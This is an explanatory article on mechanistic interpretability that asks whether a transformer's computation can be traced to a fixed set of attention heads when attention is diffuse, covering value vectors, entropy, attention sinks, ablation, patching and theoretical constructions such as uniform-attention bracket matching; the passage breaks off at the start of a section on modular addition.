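# Can a transformer's computation be traced to a fixed set of attention heads when its attention is diffuse?

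## Attention heads, value vectors and what it means to recover a computation

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, most often text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes an output by passing information between positions in the sequence. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training sets their billions of weights automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure a finished model uses to reach its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct that procedure from the weights and from the numbers the network computes as it runs. Many of them study attention heads, the small units that carry information from one position to another, and they typically attribute a model's ability to do a task to a short list of heads.

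Some models solve a task with heads that spread attention thinly over many positions. A plot of the attention then shows no obvious pattern, and removing heads one at a time changes almost nothing. Such a model might have a compact procedure that the usual plots fail to show, or it might have none. The difference matters when someone claims that a model does not carry out some computation, because that claim is only as reliable as the method used to look for the computation.

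### How a head works

Much of this research uses the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At every position the model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token at that position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer (many papers call it an MLP). Each head and each feed-forward layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. Because every part adds its output, this final vector is the sum of the starting code and one contribution from each head and each feed-forward layer.

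Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Only attention heads combine information from different positions, so any task that depends on two words at once has to use attention somewhere. Even a fairly small language model like Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads to search, with 32 in each of its 36 layers.

For a single head, let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. The head's output at position $i$ takes three steps:

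$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i .$$

The head computes a value vector $v_j$ at each position. It adds the value vectors up, each multiplied by an attention weight $A_{ij}$, which is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The output matrix $W_O$ then converts the sum into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. The weights themselves come from two further matrices, which produce a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$:

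$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. This function, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. In most language models the sums run only over the current position and earlier ones.

A head therefore has two separable parts. The query-key circuit ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) determines how much weight each position gets. The value pathway ($W_V$ and $W_O$) determines what the head copies from those positions and passes on. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, store all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed. In a simplified transformer with attention heads but no feed-forward layers, the second run's output scores are a linear function of the input tokens.

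An attention map plots $A_{ij}$ and contains no information about $W_V$ or $W_O$. Two heads can therefore have identical maps even if one writes a long vector that determines the answer and the other writes almost nothing.

### Measuring how far attention spreads

Attention is diffuse when a head's weights spread over many positions and no position receives a large share. The usual measure is the entropy of one row of weights,

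$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij}.$$

With four positions, the sharp pattern (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The uniform pattern (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has an entropy of $\log 4$, or about 1.39 nats, which is the maximum for four positions. Because the maximum rises with the number of positions, many studies divide entropy by it. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does this for image models, so a head that attends to a single position scores 0 and a uniform head scores 1. The sharp pattern scores 0.12.

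Attention heads in trained models range from sharp to diffuse. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found heads in BERT, an early language model, that typically gave no word more than 10% of their attention, especially in the lower layers. It described their output as roughly a bag of vectors for the whole sentence. In the last layer, attention from BERT's special summary token had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equal to that of an even spread over 49 positions. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted entropy for each query and found that some heads stayed sharp throughout, while the entropy of others rose and fell. Diffuseness is therefore a property of a head on a particular input, and a single figure for a whole model hides much of this variation.

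Averaging attention weights across heads can produce a diffuse pattern even when no head's attention is diffuse. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reasoning models, averages the weights over all heads in a layer before it computes the entropy. That may suit its purpose, but if four heads each put all their attention on a different one of four positions, every head has zero entropy and the averaged pattern has the maximum.

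### When 90% of the attention carries nothing

Low entropy can mislead as well. Suppose a head gives weight 0.90 to the first token of a text and 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02 to the three words after it. The first token's value vector is zero. The other three are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 10). The weighted sum is

$$0.90\,(0,0) + 0.06\,(10,0) + 0.02\,(0,10) + 0.02\,(0,10) = (0.6,\ 0.4).$$

All of the content comes from the remaining 10% of the attention. If we drop the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to one, they become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the weighted sum becomes (6, 4), which has the same direction as before but is ten times as long. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives the general form. When the first value vector is close to zero, the head's output is a weighted average over the other tokens, multiplied by one minus the first token's weight, so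 the first token controls the size of the output.

The entropy of the full pattern is 0.42 nats, 30% of its maximum, which looks fairly sharp. Among only the three words that contribute anything, the entropy is 0.95 nats, 86% of its maximum. The gap widens with longer texts. If 100 other positions share the 10% equally, the normalised entropy of the whole pattern is only 0.17, even though attention is uniform across the positions that carry content.

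Attention often concentrates on a single token, called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token on a typical prompt. They also studied a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends mostly to the first token, which has the shortest value vector of all. The softmax forces the head to put its attention somewhere, and putting it on a token with such a short value vector lets the head do almost nothing.

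"Close to zero" is an idealisation. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured five open models and found that the first token's value vector had a median length between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical one. With a 90/10 split, a ratio of 0.05 means the first token contributes a vector of length 0.045, while the other tokens together contribute at most 0.10. At a ratio of 0.30, the first token contributes 0.27. It is certain to contribute more than the rest once the ratio is above one ninth. The example still works in language models because the first position can attend only to itself, so its value vector cannot hold anything about later words. If every text opens with the same start marker, that vector is the same every time, and even a long one adds only a fixed vector scaled by the attention weight.

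Image transformers have no such restriction, and sinks with similar attention maps can do different things. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two such groups of sinks in a large image model. In one group, the value vectors were less than a fifth of the normal length, which effectively switched the heads off. In the other, the vectors had normal length and the heads sent much the same information to every position. Some newer language models remove part of this ambiguity by design. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, each head in GPT-OSS has a learned sink that is not a token, and the model discards the attention it receives. The weights on actual tokens therefore sum to less than one and need rescaling before entropy is computed from them.

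### Spread over positions and spread over heads

Attention is diffuse when a single head spreads its weights over many positions. This is easy to confuse with distributed computation, in which many heads each contribute part of the result, but either can occur without the other.

| | Few heads do the work | Many heads each do a part |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated attention** | One head puts nearly all its weight on the previous word and copies it. | Dozens of heads all pick out the same relevant word, and each adds a small push towards the answer. |
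| **Diffuse attention** | One head attends equally to every symbol in a line of code and so compares the number of opening and closing brackets. | Dozens of heads each average over a whole article, and their weak hints about its topic add up. |

The bracket counter is a head whose attention map doesn't show what it computes. Its value is +1 for an opening bracket, −1 for a closing one and 0 for anything else. With equal weights over $n$ symbols, the head's sum is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, divided by $n$, which is zero exactly when the two numbers are equal. The weights are uniform on every input, so only the values distinguish opening brackets from closing ones.

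For clear attention combined with many heads there is a well-studied case in real language models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models of three to four billion parameters a list of sentences, each followed by an invented label such as "foo" or "bar", and then a new sentence to label. About ninety heads in the upper layers look up the labels of earlier sentences that belong to the same class as the new one. A single one of these heads already tells the two classes apart in its attention pattern, so the signal is not weak. The heads' outputs are weak. None of them contributes more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer's score, and an answer of 1.3 nats therefore needs at least seven. (A lead of 2 nats means that the model prefers one label by a factor of about seven.)

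### Testing a set of heads

Recovering a computation means finding a description, much shorter than the weights, that predicts what the model will do when someone alters its internal values. The description must do more than fit the model's normal behaviour, because quite different procedures can give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

The best-known way to describe a transformer's computation is a fixed head set, a single list of heads claimed to perform the computation for all inputs of a task. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of how GPT-2 Medium handles syllogisms, applies the two standard tests. A head set is necessary if removing it makes the model worse at the task, and sufficient if the model can still perform the task with every other head removed.

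Removing a head's contribution is called ablation. The simplest method replaces the head's output with zeros. The alternative is to replace it with the head's average output over a collection of texts, which keeps whatever the head always writes and removes only what varies with the input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider using the average slightly more principled than using zeros, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that zeros risk pushing the model into states that never occur in normal use, and the resulting damage would look like evidence that the head mattered.

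A set of heads has to be tested for both necessity and sufficiency, because heads can meet one condition without the other. If two heads do the same job, either may be sufficient alongside the rest of the set, so neither is necessary. Removing one then suggests that it is unimportant, but removing both shows that the computation needs at least one of them. If two heads have to work together, each is necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

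Activation patching is more selective than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one value with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that value carried information about the landmark. Both prompts have the same grammar and concern a location, so the comparison excludes the parts of the model that handle those features. A failed patch is weaker evidence. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that there may be several redundant circuits, or that the behaviour may depend on a direction spread over many parts of the model.

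In a working model, patching can also separate where a head looks, which depends on its keys, from what it copies, which depends on its values. When Gao and Gao swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, patching the value vectors at the label positions into the eight sharpest lookup heads shifted the answer by 2.16 nats in the expected direction. Patching the keys shifted it by 0.56 nats the wrong way. When they left the labels alone and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the pattern reversed. Patching the keys of the eight heads accounted for 0.55 nats of the change, while patching the values shifted the answer slightly the wrong way.

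### One list for all inputs

The claim that one small set of heads is sufficient for every input is much stronger than the claim that each input has some small sufficient set. If a thousand prompts each need ten heads, but different ones, the weaker claim is true and the stronger one may be false. Pooling the thousand lists always produces a fixed set, but it could contain nearly every head in the model, and a fixed set is informative only if it is small.

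Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the lists of important components agree between prompts. For each of 1,000 prompts, they ranked all heads and feed-forward layers by estimated effect and kept the top 10%. Components that recurred in at least half of the prompts for a task made up a median of 88.6% of a prompt's own list across models and tasks. That share fell to an average of 60.8% for components present in 85% of prompts, and 38.5% for those present in all of them. Even the components that recur are weak evidence for a fixed list of heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the model they examined most closely, the components shared across tasks were mostly feed-forward layers, and the few heads among them had general-purpose roles. Some of the disagreement between prompts may come from the ranking method, since a second scoring method produced task lists that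 overlapped only slightly with those of the first.

The list of heads can change from input to input even if the procedure does not. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models, using rare words for some and common words for others. The circuits differed in their connections, yet they worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The search had selected different but interchangeable parts. The list can also change because some heads are active only on certain inputs. Gemma's apostrophe head, for example, could belong to a fixed set and still be idle on every text without an apostrophe.

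### Four hypotheses

When a model solves a task with diffuse attention and no obvious group of responsible heads, four explanations are possible.

The first possibility is that a few heads perform the computation through their value vectors. A short fixed set of heads would then pass both tests, even though its attention maps show nothing useful. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) shows how compact the value side of a head can be. It traces subject-verb agreement to one head and 18 feed-forward neurons, and essentially all of the head's effect runs through a single dimension of its output.

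The second hypothesis is that a real mechanism exists but is spread over many heads. If so, a short list of heads would fail to capture it, but a description in other terms would succeed. Among the heads that mark each label with the class of its sentence, Gao and Gao found none that carried more than 5% of the effect. Knocking out six heads they had singled out did no more harm than knocking out six at random. Yet for a given task these heads write one direction in the residual stream, so what they write can be described very briefly. Under the attention superposition hypothesis, single heads also take part in several such operations at once. A spread-out mechanism can still have a fixed set of heads, since the heads that Gao and Gao name in their long list together reproduce the behaviour.

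The decisive steps may also happen mainly in the feed-forward layers. Heads still have to bring the relevant words together, but a broad, unselective mixture might be enough. Patching the feed-forward layers would then change the answer, and changing the fine detail of the attention weights would hardly matter. This is a serious possibility because feed-forward layers dominate Li and Subramani's lists. However, the same layers also appear for unrelated tasks, so they may simply be parts that the model needs in general.

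Finally, there may be no mechanism, meaning that no description much shorter than the weights predicts how the model behaves under intervention. The model would still compute its answers, but through a great many small adjustments that follow no common rule. This is the hardest of the four possibilities to establish, because a search can also fail when a mechanism exists but the search is too weak to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they reported finding no separate mechanisms for rare and common words. They trained small transformers that did use different parts for two different rules, confirmed that their method detected the difference, and stated how small an effect it could have missed.

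## What can be proved about diffuse attention

A transformer can compute exact answers with heads whose attention is diffuse or even uniform. Two examples small enough to work by hand prove this. They also show how someone who inspects or removes heads one at a time can misjudge what the heads do together.

### Counting with uniform attention

At each position, the bracket counter described earlier outputs the nesting depth (the number of brackets still open) divided by the number of symbols so far. This is not quite enough to recover the depth. After "(" the output is 1/1, and after "((" it is 2/2, so two different depths give the same number. The problem is general, because writing a string twice in a row leaves its average unchanged.

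*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) solves it with a start marker. The marker has a 1 in a second coordinate, where every bracket has a 0.

| String so far | Depth | Output without marker | Output with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (( | 2 | 1 | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (() | 1 | 1/3 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| (()( | 2 | 1/2 | (2/5, 1/5) |

With the marker, the first coordinate divided by the second is exactly the depth. Transformers normalise their vectors, or rescale them to a standard length, so the network doesn't have to carry out the division. Normalisation turns (1/2, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4) into one vector, and (2/3, 1/3) and (2/5, 1/5) into another. Each depth then has its own direction, however long the string is.

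The head's attention map reveals nothing about this count, but ablation would, because removing the head destroys it.

### An exact lookup from two vague heads

In the next example, ablation gives confusing results too. Suppose a text has two positions with contents $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the task is to copy $x_1$. Head A has attention weights (0.6, 0.4), and its value pathway multiplies what it reads by 3. Head B has weights (0.4, 0.6), and its value pathway multiplies by −2. The residual stream receives the sum:

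$$3\,(0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2) - 2\,(0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2) = 1.0\,x_1 + 0\,x_2 .$$

Together, the two heads copy the first position exactly, and their output does not depend on the second. Yet each head has an attention entropy of 0.67 nats, 97% of the maximum for two positions, and the average of their attention maps is uniform.

Removing head B leaves $1.8x_1 + 1.2x_2$, and removing head A leaves $-0.8x_1 - 1.2x_2$. Both results mix the two positions, and the size of the error depends on what those positions contain.

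| Contents ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Both heads | Head A alone | Head B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| (1, −1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (1, −3) | 1.0 | −1.8 | 2.8 |

If the contents are always +1 or −1 and the test checks only the sign of the output, head A alone always gets the sign right. A researcher would conclude that head A is sufficient and head B does nothing. With a wider range of contents, head A alone gets some signs wrong, and neither head is sufficient. The conclusion about each head therefore depends on the inputs and the measure of success, even though the mechanism is the same.

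This arrangement would require very precise weights if both heads attended almost uniformly. For example, if the weights were (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), the value pathways would have to multiply by 25.5 and −24.5. A change of 0.01 in head A's weights would then shift its contribution from each position by about 0.26, compared with 0.03 in the original example.

The multipliers also work for only one text length. Suppose head A gives a marked position 1.5 times the weight of each other position, and head B gives each other position 1.5 times the weight of the marked one. With two positions, this produces the weights above. With 100 positions, the marked position gets 1.5% of head A's attention and 0.7% of head B's, so multiplying by 3 and −2 would give it a share of only 3% in the output. Equal and opposite multipliers depend less on length. They always produce the marked position's value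 minus the average of all the others, scaled by the difference between the two heads' weights on the marked position. At 100 positions that difference is 0.008, so later layers would have to amplify a very small signal.

### Longer texts flatten attention

The same dilution affects single heads. If the scores that go into the softmax span a range $\delta$ over $n$ positions, attention is sharpest when one position has the top score and all the others have the bottom one. The largest possible weight is then

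$$A_{\max} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}.$$

If a head's attention scores span a range of 5, the largest weight it can give one position is about 0.60 over 100 positions but only 0.015 over 10,000. Its attention map therefore looks fairly sharp on the short text and diffuse on the long one, even though the head follows the same rule on both. Keeping 90% of the attention on one position requires a range of 6.8 at 100 positions and 11.4 at 10,000.

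*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this flattening is unavoidable as the text grows, provided the transformer has a finite vocabulary and continuous layers. A continuous feed-forward layer maps a bounded region of vectors to another bounded region, and an attention head only averages vectors inside such a region. The scores therefore stay within a fixed range however long the text becomes. Since each weight is at most $e^{\delta}/n$, every weight in every head that attends to the whole text eventually falls below any chosen threshold.

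They also trained a model with a single head on sets of at most 16 items to find the largest item and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Attention also became more diffuse as the sets grew. Sharpening the softmax when entropy was high raised accuracy at 1,024 items only slightly, to 57.7%.

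The theorem does not establish when a particular head will flatten. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured score ranges in the heads of two open language models. The average range in Gemma 2B was 5.69, which would limit the largest attention weight to about 7% at that length. The widest range in Gemma 7B was 32.74, and a head with that range could stay sharp on a text of more than 100 trillion tokens. For practical purposes, then, only some heads have to be diffuse on long texts.

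How widely attention spreads depends on the similarity and size of an input's elements as well as on the input's length. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), which studies models that pool many elements into one prediction, finds that attention is nearly uniform when the elements resemble each other, because their scores are almost equal. *SSA* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which one unusually large element receives nearly all the attention whether or not it is relevant.

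Veličković and colleagues draw a pessimistic conclusion about what they call sharp functions, such as finding a maximum, whose output depends on a fixed number of inputs regardless of how many there are. They also doubt that subtracting one attention pattern from another after the softmax, as the Differential Transformer architecture does, would avoid the problem. The two-head lookup has the same weakness. The researchers' argument doesn't rule out counting, which uses all the inputs and doesn't need any single weight to stay large.

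### Matching brackets without looking for the match

Counting is an easy case for uniform attention because the order of the symbols hardly matters. Matching several types of bracket is harder. After "[()", the next closing bracket has to be "]", because "[" is the most recent bracket still open. The textbook method keeps the open brackets in a stack, a list whose entries are added and removed at one end. A head that always attended to the last open bracket would be easy to interpret, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

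Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer can solve the task in many other ways. Their main theorem concerns models with two layers, for strings with a limited nesting depth. It assumes a minimal first layer, meaning that this layer's output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. To predict perfectly at every length, the second layer must satisfy what they call the balance condition. Let $e_o$ and $e_c$ be the first layer's output vectors for an opening bracket and the closing bracket that matches it. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the vectors for any two closing brackets that leave something open. Then

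$$(e_o - e_c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e_1 - e_2) = 0 .$$

The difference in attention score between an opening bracket and its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket attends to them. The ratio of their attention weights is then constant, so the model can give them opposite value vectors, with lengths that make the weighted vectors cancel exactly. This removes completed pairs, which don't affect what comes next, from the sum.

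The proof that this condition is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, a standard argument in the theory of formal languages that repeats part of a string many times. The strings "[()" and "{()" need different closing brackets. Suppose "[" contributes the vector (1, 0) to the second layer's sum, "{" contributes (0, 1), and each completed pair leaves a small residue of (0.1, 0.1). If we add pairs until each string contains 1,000 of them, the correct answers don't change, but the sums become (101, 100) and (100, 101). After normalisation, these vectors are less than one degree apart. With enough pairs, a continuous feed-forward network makes practically the same prediction for both strings. That prediction must be wrong for at least one of them, so the residue has to be exactly zero.

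The condition is also sufficient if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent and the second layer has a large enough feed-forward network. It allows almost any attention pattern, including uniform attention, since $W_K$ and $W_Q$ can both be zero. Wen and colleagues use this to construct a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers, a start marker and no information about position, which solves the task at any length. Its first layer finds the depth by counting. In its second layer, each opening bracket adds a vector in a direction reserved for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket adds the opposite vector. For "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, leaving only the direction for "[". The sum therefore represents exactly the brackets that are still open, which is what a stack would hold. This short description covers the whole computation,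 but none of it can be seen in the attention maps.

The construction depends on normalising the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, as Wen and colleagues do. A standard GPT layer adds first and normalises afterwards. In that arrangement, the sum over open brackets shrinks towards zero as the text grows, while the rest of the residual stream does not. They point out that the balance condition is then no longer enough for perfect prediction at every length. It may still be enough up to some maximum length.

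A separate theorem concerns weight matrices. If a transformer has random weights and is considerably larger than a given target, then with high probability it can be made to closely approximate the target by pruning, which means setting some of its weights to zero. Some layers of the large network are not needed for this and can pass their input along unchanged. These idle layers can be at any depth, so for any matrix in the large network, there are two prunings that compute different functions but have identical entries in that matrix, and inspecting that matrix alone cannot distinguish them. The theorem covers pruned random networks and one matrix at a time, so it does not rule out identifying a function from several matrices together.

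Wen and colleagues limit their criticism to "myopic" methods, meaning those that examine individual components alone. They state that their results do not contradict mechanistic interpretability and that researchers can still work out the circuits of a particular model. Their uniform-attention construction supports this, because anyone who studied both layers together, including the value vectors, could find the cancelling pairs.

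### What averaging can compute in principle

Theorists have also studied what averaging attention can do in general, beyond the task of matching brackets. They often replace the softmax with average-hard attention, in which a head divides its attention equally among all positions that tie for the highest score and ignores the rest. Attention can then range from uniform, when every position ties, to entirely on one position, when that position alone has the highest score.

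*Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) proves that constant-depth threshold circuits can reproduce any average-hard transformer whose numerical precision grows logarithmically with input length. This gives an upper limit on what such transformers can compute. A threshold circuit is a network of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow polynomially with input length, but the number on any path from input to output must stay within a fixed limit. A single program using very little memory can construct the circuit for each input length.

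Majority gates suit diffuse attention because a uniform head with a value of +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0 has a positive output exactly when the ones outnumber the zeros. The precision requirement also makes sense, because in a string of a million symbols, one more open bracket changes the counter's output by only a millionth.

However, Strobl's theorem shows only that threshold circuits can do whatever these transformers can, and leaves open whether the reverse is true. It also doesn't guarantee a compact mechanism. A circuit whose size grows with the square or cube of the input length is not a short description, and the program that constructs it has the transformer's own weights built in.

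### Why a model might need many heads

The constructions so far need at most two heads in a layer. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) gives a different kind of argument for why a model might spread its work over many heads even if each query has only one position to find. Adler asks how many relations between tokens a single attention layer can store. A relation might be that one particular word should attend to another whenever both appear. The layer's total key dimension, which is the number of heads multiplied by the length of each head's key vectors, is fixed.

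In the simplest case, each item has one relation and its own coordinate. Adler gives each target a random signature of +1s and −1s as its key, and gives each source its target's signature as its query. With signatures of length 64, a correct match scores 64 and a wrong one typically scores about 8 above or below zero, so one head can tell them apart.

A language model has far more tokens than its token vectors have coordinates, so the vectors overlap. Each query then picks up small pieces of other items' signatures, and this interference grows with the number of relations stored in the same head. Adler shows that splitting a layer's budget among more, smaller heads lets it reliably store more relations, because each head then stores fewer of them. The budget a layer needs is roughly proportional to the number of relations divided by the dimension of the token vectors, up to logarithmic factors.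 In single-layer experiments, Adler found that the advantage of many heads persisted with a softmax, with a value pathway and in a full transformer block that used GPT-2's token vectors.

Adler's model distributes computation by assigning different relations to different heads, whereas heads A and B in the two-head lookup work on the same relation. In the version that Adler analyses most fully, the highest-scoring head alone determines the result for each relation. Attention could then be sharp on every input and each relation could have a simple explanation, yet no small fixed set of heads would cover the whole task. The argument does not show whether language models also spread single operations over several heads, as the attention superposition hypothesis proposes. Testing that hypothesis requires evidence from trained models.

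Adler's theory leaves out the value pathway, on the grounds that values can amplify what attention has selected but cannot reliably correct attention that goes to the wrong place. In the two-head lookup, however, Head B attends more to the wrong position than to the right one, and the pair still retrieves the right content because Head B's value pathway has a negative sign. A measure of capacity based only on where heads attend could therefore miss some of what the layer can do.

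### What training produces

An existence proof shows that some setting of the weights would work, but training may arrive at a different one. Wen and colleagues try to address this with an approximate version of their theorem, in which an imperfect model may leave a small residue from each completed pair, inversely proportional to the length of the string. But this version assumes an extraordinarily low error, because the model has to get even the rarest strings right. With the settings of their own experiments (two bracket types, a depth limit of four and even odds of opening or closing), the shortest strings it covers have 33 brackets, and the average squared error would have to be below about $2 \times 10^{-40}$, which no realistic training run achieves.

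The experiments are therefore better evidence about trained models. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, and all of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. Models with attention fixed to be uniform did equally well, with more than 99% accuracy, so training can find good solutions that use no attention pattern.

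When attention was free to vary, most of the patterns did not resemble a stack, and they changed with the random starting weights. Wen and colleagues compared the second-layer attention maps of 40 models on one string by summing the squared differences between their attention weights. The average distance was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random maps. It fell to 0.24 when they imposed a minimal first layer of a particular form. Starting weights alone therefore made little difference in this setting, which was the closest to the theorem, but changing the learning rate or the form of the first layer still produced different patterns.

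Most of these results concern the variety of attention patterns, and a pattern can be unusual without being diffuse. In Wen and colleagues' three-layer models, attention in the first layer was close to uniform, which would suit a depth counter. In the third layer, the average distance between attention maps was about 24 on strings of 19 brackets, which is possible only if the largest weight in each row averages at least about 0.6. The third layer's attention was therefore fairly sharp, but the positions it attended to differed between training runs. A clear pattern can also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy its input, which it did with over 90% accuracy, and its attention concentrated on closing brackets. This pattern doesn't explain the copying, which the model can do by passing each symbol along in the residual stream.

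The trained models also fell short of the exact solution. Models that were nearly perfect at the shorter lengths they were trained on did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and those that violated the balance condition more tended to make more errors. An additional training penalty discouraged predictions from changing when extra completed pairs were placed at the start of a string. It reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. In a follow-up with incomplete strings, the link between violations and errors did not appear, but the penalty still helped.

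The gap between what has been proved and what is known about trained models is wider for large language models. When Veličković and colleagues wanted to sharpen attention in Gemma 2B, adjusting the softmax to suit the existing heads would have required knowing which heads mattered for each task and what they did. They considered that a separate research project, so they fine-tuned the whole model with the modified softmax instead. The proofs show that a diffuse head in such a model could be part of an exact and simple procedure. Only experiments on the trained model can show whether it is, because that depends on the data, the architecture and the course of training.

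## Small trained models whose computation can be checked

Researchers can check a mechanism most thoroughly in a very small model that has learned an artificial task, because they know the right answer for every input and can often work out in advance which quantities a successful model has to compute. They have trained models that perform four such tasks well, but the models' attention maps show little about how they do it. The tasks are tracking a random walk, adding on a clock face, counting symbols and looking up a bit in memory.

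### Tracking a walk by averaging

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies transformers that predict random walks on a square grid. A walker starts at the origin, moves one square left, right, up or down at each step, and has to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. The model sees up to eight moves and predicts the next one. In the simplest version, the endpoint is the origin, and the best prediction depends only on the walker's position and the number of moves made, not their order. All the transformers made nearly optimal predictions.

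The smallest models have one layer with one attention head, which spreads its attention almost equally over all the moves so far. Its attention map is therefore nearly the same for every walk, and the information about the moves comes from the value vectors. Let $w_i = W_O v_i$ be the vector that the head would write if it attended only to move $i$. The researchers found that it is almost exactly a sum of three parts:

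$$w_i \approx b + a_{c_i} + p_i .$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $a_{c_i}$ depends only on the type of move $c_i$, and $p_i$ depends only on the move's place in the sequence. After $t$ moves each attention weight is about $1/t$, so the head's output is

$$o_t \approx \frac{w_1 + \dots + w_t}{t} \approx b + \frac{a_{c_1} + \dots + a_{c_t}}{t} + \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_t}{t} .$$

The codes for opposite moves point in opposite directions, so a left move cancels a right move and a down move cancels an up move. If the walker is at $(x_t, y_t)$, right moves outnumber left moves by $x_t$ and up moves outnumber down moves by $y_t$. Writing $h_t$ for the average of the position codes, we get

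$$o_t \approx b + \frac{x_t}{t}\,a_{\text{right}} + \frac{y_t}{t}\,a_{\text{up}} + h_t .$$

The head therefore outputs the walker's position divided by the number of moves, plus a vector $h_t$ that depends only on the number of moves. After right, right, up and left, the walker is at (1, 1), and the position part is (0.25, 0.25). A walker that reaches (2, 2) after eight moves gives the same position part, but the best predictions differ. The first walker has 16 steps left to get home and should go left next with a probability of 28%. The second has 12 steps left and should go left with a probability of 33%. The vector $h_t$ distinguishes the two cases, much as the start marker does for the bracket counter.

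In the model the researchers analysed most closely, terms that depend jointly on a move's type and place made up less than $2 \times 10^{-5}$ of the variance in the $w_i$. The network's design does not guarantee this, because the model normalises its vectors before computing values and could have mixed type and place. They also took the head's actual outputs, subtracted the part that best fitted $x_t/t$ and $y_t/t$, and averaged the remainder for each number of moves. The result was almost identical to the $h_t$ they calculated from the position codes. They report the same uniform attention and additive value vectors in models with up to two layers and two heads per layer, and in two harder versions of the task, one with two possible endpoints and one with obstacles.

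This strongly supports the first hypothesis, in which a few heads perform the computation through their value vectors. In a model with one layer and one head, earlier moves can affect the prediction only through that head, so the formula covers everything that the rest of the network receives about them. The feed-forward layer then converts position and time into probabilities. Models that had learned different versions of the task had very similar internal geometry immediately after attention (0.95 to 0.97 on an index with a maximum of 1, excluding the one-layer obstacle models). The similarity dropped sharply after the feed-forward layer, which suggests that attention performs a general computation and the feed-forward layer adapts the result to the task.

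One fixed head would be enough here, but the model has only one head, so almost no other result was possible. The walks are also too short to test whether the averaging still works when attention is spread over a long text. The evidence comes from fitting formulas to the model's internal values, without changing those values to check whether the model's predictions change as the formulas imply.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

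Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied addition modulo 59, where sums wrap round after 58 as hours do after 12. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value for every input. Both learned to add without errors.

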